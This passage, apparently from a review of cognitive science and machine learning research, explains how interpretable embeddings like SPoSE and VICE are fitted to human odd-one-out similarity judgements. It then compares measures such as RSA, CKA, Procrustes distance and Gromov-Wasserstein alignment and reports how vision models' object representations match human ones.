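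The penalty also merges dimensions that are nearly the same. Suppose two objects each have the value 1 on two such dimensions. Together, the dimensions contribute 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the similarity. A single dimension on which both objects have the value 1.41 contributes the same amount, but the penalty for each object falls from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on the squares of the values would not have this effect, because 1² + 1² and 1.41² are both 2. Merging leaves fewer dimensions to interpret, but it can combine properties that people distinguish.

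Requiring values to be non-negative helps make the dimensions meaningful. Without this constraint, the axes would be as arbitrary as those of a map from multidimensional scaling. For example, rotating the points by 45 degrees would move the dog from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41) and the car from (0, 2) to (−1.41, 1.41). The dot products, and so the predictions, would stay the same, but the axes would now stand for "animal minus vehicle" and "animal plus vehicle", which are hard to interpret. The constraint rules out this rotation because it gives the car a negative value. It also prevents two objects from counting as similar because both lack something. Two negative values would have a positive product and so increase the similarity, but when a lack is recorded as zero, it adds nothing.

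The result still varies a little with the random starting values, so Hebart and colleagues ran the procedure 72 times and kept the embedding whose dimensions reappeared most reliably in the other runs. It has 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "colourful". These names are one researcher's interpretations, based on the objects with high values on each dimension. For an earlier version of the embedding, other people's labels mostly agreed with his.

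### Testing the dimensions

The 66 dimensions predict 64.1% of choices on triplets that were not used to fit them. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the best possible score at 67.2%, so the embedding reaches 95% of that ceiling. Guessing alone would reach half of the ceiling, though, so the 95% makes the embedding look better than it is. The embedding covers 91% of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

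A harder test used 48 objects, one from each of 48 common categories. New participants judged all 17,296 triplets of these objects, so the researchers could calculate the similarity of each pair without a model. Zheng and colleagues tested an earlier embedding of 49 dimensions, based on the first 1.46 million judgements. They refitted it without any triplet that contained two or more of the 48 objects, so the fit used no direct evidence about any of the pairs. Its predicted similarities correlated with the measured ones at 0.90, compared with 0.39 for the best of four embeddings derived from text. Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for the 66 dimensions.

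The 49 dimensions correctly predicted 59.2% of individual choices among the 48 objects, lower than the 63.7% for random triplets, probably because no two of the 48 objects belonged to the same category. Averaging over many third items evens out such errors, so the similarities can be very accurate even when many individual predictions are wrong.

The dimensions also predict some results from other tasks. Zheng and colleagues assigned 318 objects to 23 categories by giving each object the category of its nearest neighbour, and 84.6% of the assignments were right. The dimensions predicted typicality less consistently. Zheng and colleagues measured how typical an object was by its similarity to the average of its category, and compared this with published typicality ratings. The correlation was significant for only five of the nine categories. It was 0.69 for weapons and 0.67 for vehicles, but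 −0.14 for animals.

Each object needs only a few of the 49 dimensions identified in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020), a commentary on that paper, notes that six to eleven dimensions per object, different ones for different objects, preserved 95 to 99% of the full embedding's performance. It also describes a test in which people rated objects on the dimensions after seeing only example pictures with high and low values. Their ratings could predict how similar people would judge pairs of those objects to be.

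The 66 dimensions are not an exact count of the dimensions in people's minds, because the number depends on the amount of data and the method. It rose from 49 as the researchers added judgements, partly because mixed dimensions split, such as one that had combined "plant-related" and "green". Hebart and colleagues had predicted from the smaller dataset that the number would level off at about 67.5, but that limit would apply to only one method. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026), another method fitted to the THINGS judgements needed only 35 dimensions to predict 63.97% of choices, against 64.12% for SPoSE. The similarity structure is therefore better established than any particular list of dimensions. The larger dataset did improve that structure within categories. The 66 dimensions agreed better than the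 49 with earlier similarity ratings in seven of eight datasets, with an average gain of 0.04 in the correlation.

### What VICE changes

SPoSE has no principled rule for discarding dimensions, and it needs a lot of data. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) introduces a Bayesian successor to address both problems. The new method keeps the dot products, the softmax and the non-negative values, but fits and selects the dimensions differently.

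First, VICE replaces SPoSE's sparsity penalty. That penalty grows in proportion to each value's size, which amounts to assuming beforehand that values follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and steadily fewer large ones. But the values SPoSE found had a spike near zero and a broad spread of larger values. VICE assumes a distribution of that shape, called a spike-and-slab prior. It mixes a narrow bell curve centred on zero with a wide one, which separates whether a dimension applies to an object from how strongly it applies. For example, a lemon isn't red, while a brick and a tomato are both red to different degrees.

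Second, VICE estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each value, so researchers can see how certain the value is. An object with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on some dimension almost certainly has a value above zero. With a mean of 0.2 and the same standard deviation, the probability is only 75%. For each dimension, VICE counts the objects that have at least a 95% probability of a value above zero, and it discards the dimension if there are five or fewer. Fitting can stop once the number of remaining dimensions has stayed the same for, say, 500 passes through the data.

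With all of the roughly 1.5 million THINGS judgements then available, the new method, VICE, was barely more accurate than SPoSE (63.8% against 63.7%). It needed fewer dimensions, 44 on average against 52, and 87% of its dimensions reappeared reliably across runs, compared with 81% for SPoSE. VICE's advantage was much larger when Muttenthaler and colleagues used only 5% of the judgements. SPoSE then did barely better than guessing, while VICE still did much better. For a set of 36 foods, VICE needed 5 dimensions and SPoSE 16, with similar accuracy. VICE is therefore the better choice for the small samples that most psychologists can collect, but it too assumes that all participants share one set of representations.

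### Comparisons with an anchor

In a related task, participants are given one item as the anchor and choose which of two others is more like it. For example, they might choose whether a dog is more like a cat or a car. Tamuz et al. used questions of this form in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, choosing each one to be as informative as possible given the answers so far.

An odd-one-out choice gives more information than an answer to an anchored question. Someone who picks the car as the odd one out judges dog and cat to be more alike than either dog and car or cat and car. The anchored question about the dog settles only the first of these comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues speculate that an anchor also narrows people's attention. They suggest that people may choose whichever option has more of the anchor's most prominent feature, whereas a single feature is less likely to settle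 all three comparisons in an odd-one-out trial.

Ordinal embedding turns anchored answers into a map. It places the items so that as many answers as possible agree with the distances, in the same spirit as multidimensional scaling. Because people sometimes give inconsistent answers, the program needs a rule that links distances to probabilities. Tamuz et al. used this one:

P(a is more like b than c) = (μ + d²ₐ꜀) / (2μ + d²ₐᵦ + d²ₐ꜀)

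Here dₐᵦ and dₐ꜀ are the distances from the anchor a to b and to c, and μ is a constant. If the cat is 1 unit from the dog, the car is 3 units from the dog and μ is 1, people should choose the cat with probability 10/12, or about 0.83. As in multidimensional scaling, the axes are arbitrary, so researchers who want to name the dimensions need a method like SPoSE.

*Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) shows when such comparisons are enough to recover the distances. Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the differences between them unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine that amount. Assuming that the items fit into a few dimensions makes it possible to determine, because a map with the added amount would generally need far more dimensions.

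### How many judgements are enough?

Jain and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to d·n·log(n), for n items in d dimensions. Doubling the number of items therefore slightly more than doubles the number required, while the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples and the number of possible triplets grows roughly eightfold.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used such a rule to plan a study in which language models answered anchored questions about 128 of the THINGS concepts. They give the formula as n·d·log₂(n)² and say that, with 30 dimensions, it requires at least 26,900 judgements. But log₂(128) is 7, so the formula gives 128 × 30 × 7² = 188,160. The square is probably a misprint, since the formula without it gives 26,880, close to their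 number, and agrees with the result of Jain and colleagues. Studdiford and colleagues collected 35,000 judgements from each model and held out a fifth for testing, which left 28,000 for fitting, just above the requirement.

Neither version guarantees a good embedding, because "in proportion to" leaves out a constant that depends on how noisy the answers are and how much error is acceptable. Muttenthaler and colleagues derived a stricter rule for odd-one-out judgements. To be 99.9% sure that the error rate on new triplets is less than ten percentage points above the rate on the training data, a researcher needs

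n ≥ 50 × (m·d·ln 5 + ln 1000)

Here n is the number of judgements, m is the number of items, and the rule assumes that each value can be rounded to one of five levels. For 128 items and 30 dimensions, the rule requires about 309,000 judgements. For THINGS with 66 dimensions, it requires about 9.8 million, twice as many as exist. The THINGS embedding still predicts held-out choices well, because the rule covers the worst case. All these studies test on held-out judgements, which is a more practical guide than the rule.

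### Reading choices off a network's activations

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) derived odd-one-out choices from the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, using 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. Of three photographs, they took the pair whose activations had the largest dot product, rather than the smallest distance, as the most similar, leaving the third as the odd one out. They used VICE to fit 70 dimensions to 20 million of these choices, which they could compare with the 68 dimensions they had fitted to the human choices in the same way.

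The similarity measure can change the network's answer. Dot products tend to be higher for photographs that produce large activations. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) for a dog, (0.9, 0.1) for a cat and (3, 4) for a car. The dot products are 0.9 for dog and cat, 3.0 for dog and car, and 3.1 for cat and car, so the dog is the odd one out. Cosine similarity, which divides each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, gives 0.99, 0.60 and 0.68, so the car is the odd one out. Du and colleagues used cosine distances to derive choices from the features of open-source models.

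Choices computed from a network's activations are also the same every time, unlike human choices. Disagreement among people can show which triplets are close calls, but for a network the researcher has to keep the similarities between items to see this.

### Predicting the dimensions of new images

SPoSE and VICE assign values only to objects that people or a network have already compared with others, so a new photograph has none. Mahner and colleagues avoided this for VGG-16 by fitting a linear regression that predicts its 70 dimensions from its activations. The regression explained more than 75% of the variance in every dimension, and more than 85% in most. They could then alter a photograph, or generate a new one, and see how its predicted values changed.

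That regression predicts the network's own dimensions, which came from the same activations. Predicting human dimensions is harder, because the activations may lack information that people use. Researchers have trained similar mappings from network activations to the 49 human dimensions, then calculated similarities from the predicted values. Many of the dimensions were predictable, and the calculated similarities matched human judgements better than simpler baselines did. The method can estimate human similarity judgements for pictures that nobody has judged, but the estimates depend on the network responding to a new picture much as it did to those used to fit the mapping.

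## How are human and model representations compared?

Once researchers have an embedding or a table of similarities for people and another for a model, they need a score for how well the two agree. Every such score ignores some differences. For example, the order in which software lists a network's units is arbitrary, so it should not affect the score. Researchers disagree about which other differences to ignore, such as one system varying more than the other along some dimensions.

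### Representational similarity analysis

RSA correlates two systems' tables of dissimilarities, counting each pair of items once:

RSA = corr(Dᵢⱼ, D′ᵢⱼ), over all pairs i < j

Most researchers use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Take four items, with the six pairs ranked from most to least alike:

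| Pair | Human rank | Model rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Car and bus | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat and bus | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Dog and bus | 6 | 5 | 1 |

With m pairs and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 36/210 ≈ 0.83

This correlation is weaker evidence of a match than it looks, because three of the 24 ways to assign the four names to the model's four items give a correlation of at least 0.83. A model with unrelated structure could therefore reach 0.83 or higher about one time in eight. Swapping the model's dog and cat, which makes the assignment wrong, raises the correlation to 0.94.

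If the distances are straight-line distances, rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling either system's representations leaves the score unchanged. Spearman's correlation is also unaffected by any change that keeps the pairs in the same order by distance, such as squaring every distance. The researcher must choose the types of distance and correlation.

RSA can miss fine detail. Suppose the items are 50 animals and 50 vehicles, and people judge every animal–vehicle pair less similar than any pair within a category. A model with only two distances, short within categories and long between them, would score about 0.87, even though it treats a dog as equally similar to a wolf and a goldfish. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* and propose an alternative, described below.

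### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment uses inner products in place of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table for people with one row per item and one column per dimension, and let Y be the same for the model. The researcher first centres each column by subtracting its mean, then takes the dot product of every pair of rows. Two items get a high value if they differ from the average item in the same direction. If K and L are the resulting tables for the two systems,

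CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The second form gives the same number by comparing dimensions instead of items.

In another invented example, a person's embedding has one dimension that separates animals from vehicles and a smaller one for size, while the model's embedding has only the first.

| | Person | Model |
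|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5, 1.5 | 5 |
| Cat | 5, −1.5 | 5 |
| Car | −5, −1.5 | −5 |
| Bus | −5, 1.5 | −5 |

The dot product of dog and cat is 22.75 for the person and 25 for the model, and the dot product of dog and car is −27.25 for the person and −25 for the model. The other entries are equally close, and CKA is 0.996, even though the model encodes dogs and cats identically. The person's animal–vehicle dimension varies about three times as much as the size dimension, but it counts more than a hundred times as much in the score because CKA squares quantities that are already squares.

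CKA ignores rotation, shifts and uniform scaling. The main choice in using it is the kernel, the function that gives the similarity of two items. The linear version uses dot products. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two items. A small σ makes the score depend mostly on close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels usually gave similar results. But a Gaussian kernel with a small σ makes the score depend more on which items are used. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), it needed 30,000 images to give stable values, while the linear kernel needed 10,000.

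### Procrustes distance

Procrustes alignment rotates one embedding to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what still differs. If the researcher has centred both embeddings and scaled each so that its squared entries add up to 1, the squared distance is

d² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The minimum is over every rotation or reflection Q, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a table's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the two embeddings vary together along one pair of matched directions. The distance can be calculated exactly, without searching for the best Q.

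In the example, the model needs a second column of zeros so that both embeddings have two dimensions. The squared distance is then 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 2. Studdiford and colleagues report a more intuitive version, which also allows for the best scaling:

R² = 1 − (squared error left after alignment) / (total squared variation in the human embedding)

This gives 0.92 in the example, because the missing size dimension accounts for 8% of the variation in the person's embedding. The Procrustes score therefore falls in proportion to the variation lost, whereas the CKA score barely falls. Procrustes alignment also places both sets of items in one space, so researchers can see which items are out of place.

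When the embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, researchers must add zeros to the smaller one or compress the larger one. Compression discards information, and the definition of the distance does not determine how many dimensions to keep.

### Fitted linear maps and canonical correlation

A fitted linear map can stretch and mix dimensions as well as rotate them. The researcher predicts each human dimension as a weighted sum of the model's dimensions, and calculates the share of variance that the best weights B explain:

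R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Neuroscientists use such maps to predict activity at a recording site in the brain from the units in a network. In the example, the model's one dimension predicts 92% of the variance in the person's embedding, while the person's embedding predicts the model's perfectly. This asymmetry shows that the person's embedding contains everything in the model's, plus some information that the model's lacks.

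Two systems can have different similarity structures even when the map between them fits perfectly. If a model's size dimension were a thousand times smaller than its animal–vehicle dimension, size would barely affect the model's distances, but the map could multiply it by a thousand and recover it in full. A fitted map tests whether a weighted sum can extract the information. The map can also fit by chance. When a layer has at least as many units as there are items, some set of weights will usually reproduce any human dimension exactly, or even a set of random numbers. Researchers therefore test the map on items they did not use to fit it, and often penalise large weights.

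Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) fits weights on both sides. It finds a weighted sum of the human dimensions and a weighted sum of the model's dimensions that correlate as strongly as possible across items. It then looks for another such pair that is uncorrelated with the sums already found, and continues until one system runs out of dimensions. The score is usually the average correlation:

CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

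where p is the smaller number of dimensions. In the example, p is 1 and the score is a perfect 1.

### Matching dimension by dimension

Matching individual dimensions is stricter because it does not allow any mixing. The researcher correlates each human dimension with each model dimension across all the items and pairs those that correlate most strongly. In the example, the two animal–vehicle dimensions correlate perfectly, and the person's size dimension has no match. This method directly identifies size as the dimension the model lacks, which none of the other measures does.

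Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give a version that produces a single distance:

d = min ‖X − YΠ‖

Here Π can only reorder the columns, so each dimension has exactly one match. Other versions let several human dimensions share the same best match.

Such matching makes sense only if the individual axes are meaningful. If two uncorrelated dimensions have equal variance, rotating them by 45 degrees produces new dimensions that each correlate at only 0.71 with each of the old ones. The non-negative dimensions of SPoSE and VICE are less arbitrary than most axes. But a method that merges "plant-related" with "green" will match poorly with one that separates them, even when both describe the same judgements.

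Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that weak alignment, in which two networks' representations agree up to a linear map, can imply strong alignment, in which their individual axes match. Their main theorem shows that if exact linear maps relate two networks at two successive layers, every unit in the earlier layer that the task uses must match a single unit in the other network, apart from scaling. A common type of unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so its output has a kink at zero. If one network mixed the other's units, its kinks would fall in different places, and no linear map at the next layer could remove the discrepancy. A hard task forces a network to use more of its units, so more of them must match.

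The theorem may explain why units in separately trained networks often resemble each other. It does not show how to compare a model with human judgements, because an embedding fitted to odd-one-out choices has no successive layers. Real networks are also almost never related by exact linear maps, although Yamins and Nayebi prove approximate versions of the theorem.

### The debate over invariance

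A measure is invariant to a change if the change leaves its score the same. CCA is invariant to any reversible linear change, including stretching one dimension a thousandfold. One argument for this invariance is that the next layer of a network multiplies the activations by its own weights, so it could undo any such change and the network would behave exactly as before.

Kornblith and colleagues judged invariance to every reversible linear change too permissive, partly because of a theorem. If a layer has at least as many units as there are items, and its activations for the items are linearly independent, a reversible linear change can turn any such arrangement of the items into any other. A measure with this invariance therefore gives the same score whatever the activations are. Many layers have thousands of units, far more than the number of items in a typical psychological study.

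They also argued that the size of a dimension carries information. Networks that start training from different random weights tend to develop similar large dimensions, but CCA treats large and tiny dimensions equally. Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, taking each layer of one network and looking for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a fitted linear map and 1.4% or 10.6% for CCA, depending on whether they averaged the correlations or their squares. The measures differed much less on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and all of them did reasonably well.

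Human embeddings give another reason to keep information about size. In SPoSE, larger values have more effect on people's choices, so a measure that allows any stretching would lose information about how much each dimension matters to people.

Williams and colleagues instead criticized CKA and RSA for not yielding a true metric, meaning a distance that obeys the three rules Tversky questioned for human similarity. Both measures are symmetric but can break the triangle inequality. Suppose model A encodes only animal against vehicle, model C encodes only size, and model B encodes both equally. CKA is 0.71 for A and B, 0.71 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. Subtracting each from 1 gives distances of 0.29, 0.29 and 1, so the distance from A to C is 0.58 through B but 1 directly. A program that groups models by similarity might put A and C together because both are close to B, although they have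 nothing in common.

Williams and colleagues showed that many existing measures need only a small correction to become true metrics. In this example, treating each score as the cosine of an angle gives 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy the triangle inequality. They also defined a family of metrics, called shape metrics, based on Procrustes alignment. Depending on the metric, the researcher may reorder the dimensions, rotate them, or rescale them so that all directions vary equally before rotating them. The last option gives a metric version of CCA, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls the amount of rescaling. A true metric matters most for mapping or grouping hundreds of models, and much less for checking which of two models is closer to people.

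Neither argument establishes which measure responds to the differences that matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this by damaging representations. They deleted principal components, the directions along which activations vary, from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the directions with the least variation. At each stage, they measured how well a simple classifier could tell positive film reviews from negative ones using what remained. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two networks with different starting weights.

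| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then (originally 80%, chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The weighted form of CCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original activations. It detected damage soonest, but it was also very sensitive to differences in the starting weights. By this measure, the seventh layers of two networks with different starting weights were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network.

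Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger distances between representations corresponded to larger differences in performance. Procrustes distance was the most consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.58 on the language tests, but CKA (0.56) and weighted CCA (0.54) were close. CKA was slightly better than Procrustes distance at distinguishing layers of different depths and clearly worse at detecting deleted components. On a test of unfamiliar problems involving numbers, all three measures had correlations between 0.03 and 0.12. Procrustes distance is therefore a sensible default, but a small distance does not guarantee that two models will behave alike on new problems.

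Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can fall almost to zero when little of importance has changed. They took an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures and moved some of them far away from the rest, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. The same linear classifier could label more than 90% of the pictures correctly before and after the move. Moving just one picture far enough also greatly reduced the score, because its dot products became much larger than all the others. RSA with Spearman's correlation has some protection against this. One outlier among 100 items can move the 99 pairs that include it to the bottom of the similarity ranking, but the other 4,851 pairs stay in the same order.

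Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs much the same. They could make the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree or a goblin, and accuracy, originally 85.9%, never fell below 85.3%. Ordinary training does not aim for such results, and they accept that these distortions may not arise in many applications. But nobody would notice an outlier from the score alone, so they recommend using several measures and plotting the data.

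*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for such measures, distinguishes two ways to obtain a right answer to test a measure against. One is to check whether differences in representation correspond to differences in the models' predictions, much as Ding and colleagues did. The other is to build groups of models that should be similar within each group and different between groups. Both test how well a measure compares networks with each other. Testing how well it compares networks with people is harder, because researchers cannot delete components from a person's concepts and see what changes.

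### Matching items without labels

All the measures so far rely on the researcher to specify that the human "dog" corresponds to the model's "dog". Gromov-Wasserstein alignment withholds this information. It receives two unlabelled tables of distances and looks for the matching that makes them agree best:

GW = min Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Γᵢₖ is the share of the total weight that links human item i to model item k, and the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. The penalty for matching i with k and j with l is the squared difference between the distance from i to j and the distance from k to l. Every item has the same total weight, which the program can divide among several partners. After the program finishes, the researcher uses the labels to calculate the matching rate, the share of items whose strongest link is to the correct partner.

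The four-item example shows why this is a stricter test than RSA. If we treat the ranks as distances and consider only one-to-one matchings, the correct matching leaves a total squared difference of 6 across the six pairs. Two incorrect matchings leave only 2, so the program would select either of them over the correct one. One swaps the model's dog and cat and gets half the items right. The other matches dog with bus, cat with car, car with dog, and bus with cat, and gets none right. The RSA score for the same tables was 0.83. Matching succeeds only if the tables agree closely enough for each item's pattern of distances to identify it.

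Pairing a human "mug" with a model's "cup" is a small error but counts as a complete failure, so Takahashi and colleagues also report how often an item's strongest link is to something in the right category. They applied the method to the human THINGS judgements and the final layers of various vision models. A random one-to-one matching of 1,854 objects would get about 0.05% right. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, got about 20% right. Models trained on pictures alone, without labels or captions, did no better than chance on individual objects, although they formed broad groups similar to human ones. An earlier large study using RSA had found that models trained in these different ways were about equally similar to people.

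The two sets of distances must be on comparable scales. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) describes one solution, adjusting the values so that both tables have the same overall distribution. The program can also produce a poor matching because it cannot try them all, so Takahashi and colleagues used 500 runs with different settings and random starting points. They report both the run with the smallest mismatch between the two sets of distances and the run with the highest matching rate. Choosing the second requires the correct labels, so it is not fully unsupervised, but they calculated chance levels in the same way to allow for this.

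Researchers can use Gromov-Wasserstein alignment alongside RSA. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) reports results from both methods for colour similarities from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people with and without typical colour vision. If the RSA score is high but the alignment's matching rate is low, the systems probably share a broad structure but differ in detail.

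### Do the measures agree in practice?

Procrustes R², CKA and RSA often rank models in nearly the same order. When Studdiford and colleagues compared language models with people, the correlation across models was 0.99 between Procrustes R² and CKA, 0.97 between Procrustes R² and RSA, and 0.98 between CKA and RSA. But their models ranged from very poor to fairly good, with Procrustes scores from 0.03 to 0.49, and almost any reasonable measure can separate models that far apart. The study also used 30-dimensional embeddings fitted to each model's answers, which avoids some of the problems of comparing activations from layers of different widths.

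Agreement is weaker among models of similar quality. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. The rankings from RSA, CKA and Procrustes alignment correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. When they left out untrained networks and other controls, the correlations among the remaining 16 representations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and for English alone the lowest was 0.64. Changing how they calculated distances reversed the conclusion in four of five configurations. (The choice of items mattered even more.)

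Scores from different measures can't be compared directly, even when the rankings agree. In the same study, untrained networks typically scored 0.50 on RSA, 0.67 on CKA and 0.83 on a similarity score based on Procrustes alignment. A score of 0.83 would therefore be well above the untrained baseline on RSA but no better than it on the Procrustes score. An untrained version of the same model is a useful comparison for any of these measures.

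The best choice depends on which differences matter for the question:

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Choices left to the researcher | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Rotation, shifts and uniform scaling, with straight-line distances; any change that keeps the order of the pairs, with Spearman's correlation | Type of distance and correlation | Comparing overall similarity structure, especially when only judgements of similarity are available |
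| Linear CKA | Rotation, shifts, uniform scaling | Whether to use another kernel instead | Finding corresponding layers and comparing the largest dimensions |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection and shifts; uniform scaling if the researcher allows it | How to equalise the number of dimensions; whether to allow scaling | A general default, and finding items that are out of place |
| Fitted linear map | Any stretching or mixing of the predicting system's dimensions, and anything extra it contains | Direction of prediction, penalty on large weights, which items to hold out | Testing whether a model contains the information needed to predict human dimensions |
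| Canonical correlation | Any reversible linear change to either system | How to weight the correlations; how many dimensions to keep | Finding shared information when there are many more items than dimensions |
| Matching dimension by dimension | Order of the dimensions; their scale too, if the researcher uses correlations | How to derive the dimensions; whether several can share a match | Identifying which human dimensions a model has or lacks |
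| Gromov-Wasserstein alignment | Rotation, shifts and the names of the items | Type and scaling of distances, search settings | Testing whether agreement extends to individual items |

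## Do vision models organise objects as people do?

Vision models agree with people about which objects are similar more often than chance, but usually less often than people agree with one another. Many are good at telling categories apart but poor at judging which categories belong together. Even when a model and a person choose the same object, they can base that choice on different properties.

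### Early comparisons

*Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2018) compared four image classifiers with human ratings of six sets of 120 photographs. The classifiers had all learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds.

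VGG, the best of the four models, explained 58% of the variance in people's ratings of animals and 51% for cars, but only 27% for fruits, 27% for vegetables and 19% for furniture. Noise in the ratings cannot fully explain the low scores, because the furniture ratings had a reliability of 0.65. Maps and tree diagrams of the animals showed distinct clusters and a sensible taxonomy when drawn from people's ratings, but neither when drawn from VGG's activations.

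Peterson and colleagues then gave each of VGG's units its own weight, fitted to the human ratings. This raised the variance explained to 84% for animals and 67% for furniture. A control version of the test gave smaller gains, to 74% and 35%. VGG's activations therefore contained more of the information behind people's judgements than the unweighted similarities showed.

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) investigated what makes one vision model more human-like than another. They computed odd-one-out choices from many models' activations and compared them with the THINGS judgements. Models that classified ImageNet photographs better were hardly any better at matching people's choices (a correlation of 0.099).

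To separate the possible causes, the researchers compared models that differed in only one respect. Models with different architectures, meaning different arrangements of layers, matched people about equally well if they had the same training objective. The number of parameters made no difference. But models with the same architecture, ResNet-50, varied substantially when their objectives differed. Some models that learn from unlabelled photographs are trained only to give two altered copies of a photograph similar representations. Others are also trained to give different photographs dissimilar representations, and these matched people better. The researchers reached the same conclusions about architecture, size and objective when they used two sets of multi-arrangement judgements.

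Training data also mattered. Its effect was clearest after Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map from each model's activations to human choices and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. Models trained on captioned pictures, or on a very large labelled collection, then matched 60 to 61.5% of choices. VICE, which is fitted directly to human choices, reaches about 64%, and the noise ceiling is 67%. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, but their size had little effect on the result, so the researchers doubted that more data alone would close the gap.

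The models also did better on some concepts than others. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by the VICE dimension that best explained the human choice. Most models represented food and animals well, but had more trouble with sports equipment and royal objects. Models trained on ImageNet made many errors on sports triplets even when VICE predicted that people would nearly all agree, whereas models trained on captions made almost none. A football and a tennis racket look different, so captions may help by mentioning what the objects are for.

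### Treating a network as a participant

An overall score does not show which properties a model and people agree on, so Mahner and colleagues treated VGG-16 as a participant in the odd-one-out task. They fitted 70 dimensions to 20 million of its simulated choices and 68 dimensions to 4.7 million human choices.

The two similarity matrices correlated at 0.55, so each accounted for about 30% of the variance in the other. When the researchers paired each human dimension with the network dimension most like it, the best pairs correlated at 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually from there. Accounting for 95% of the variance that the matrices shared took 40 of the network's 70 dimensions, so the moderate overall agreement came from many partial matches rather than a few close ones.

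Two experts from the laboratory, who did not know which dimensions came from people, then classified each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. They agreed on 82% of the dimensions, and a third expert settled the rest. Most human dimensions were semantic, while visual and mixed dimensions made up a much larger share of the network's. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. The bias was weaker but still present in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

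Even a network dimension with a familiar name could differ from its human counterpart. Animals consistently had high values on the human "animal" dimension. On the matching network dimension, some animals had very low values, while cages, mesh and various natural objects had high ones. A "string" dimension also included thin, curvy things that were not string.

Mahner and colleagues had already checked the network's dimensions with three standard methods. They mapped which parts of a photograph raised a dimension's value, generated new pictures with high values, and altered colours, shapes and backgrounds. All three largely supported the names given to the dimensions. Only the comparison with human dimensions revealed the cages and mesh, so a dimension that passes the usual checks may still cover different things from the human concept.

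### The same choice for different reasons

Next, the researchers tested which dimensions each choice depended on by removing one dimension at a time from an embedding and measuring how much the probability of the original choice changed. In an invented example with two dimensions, a person and a network both pair a strawberry with a tomato and leave out a hammer, which has a value of zero on both dimensions.

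| | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| "Food" value of strawberry and tomato | 2 | 1 |
| "Red" value of strawberry and tomato | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of pairing them | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability without "food" | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Probability without "red" | 0.96 | 0.58 |

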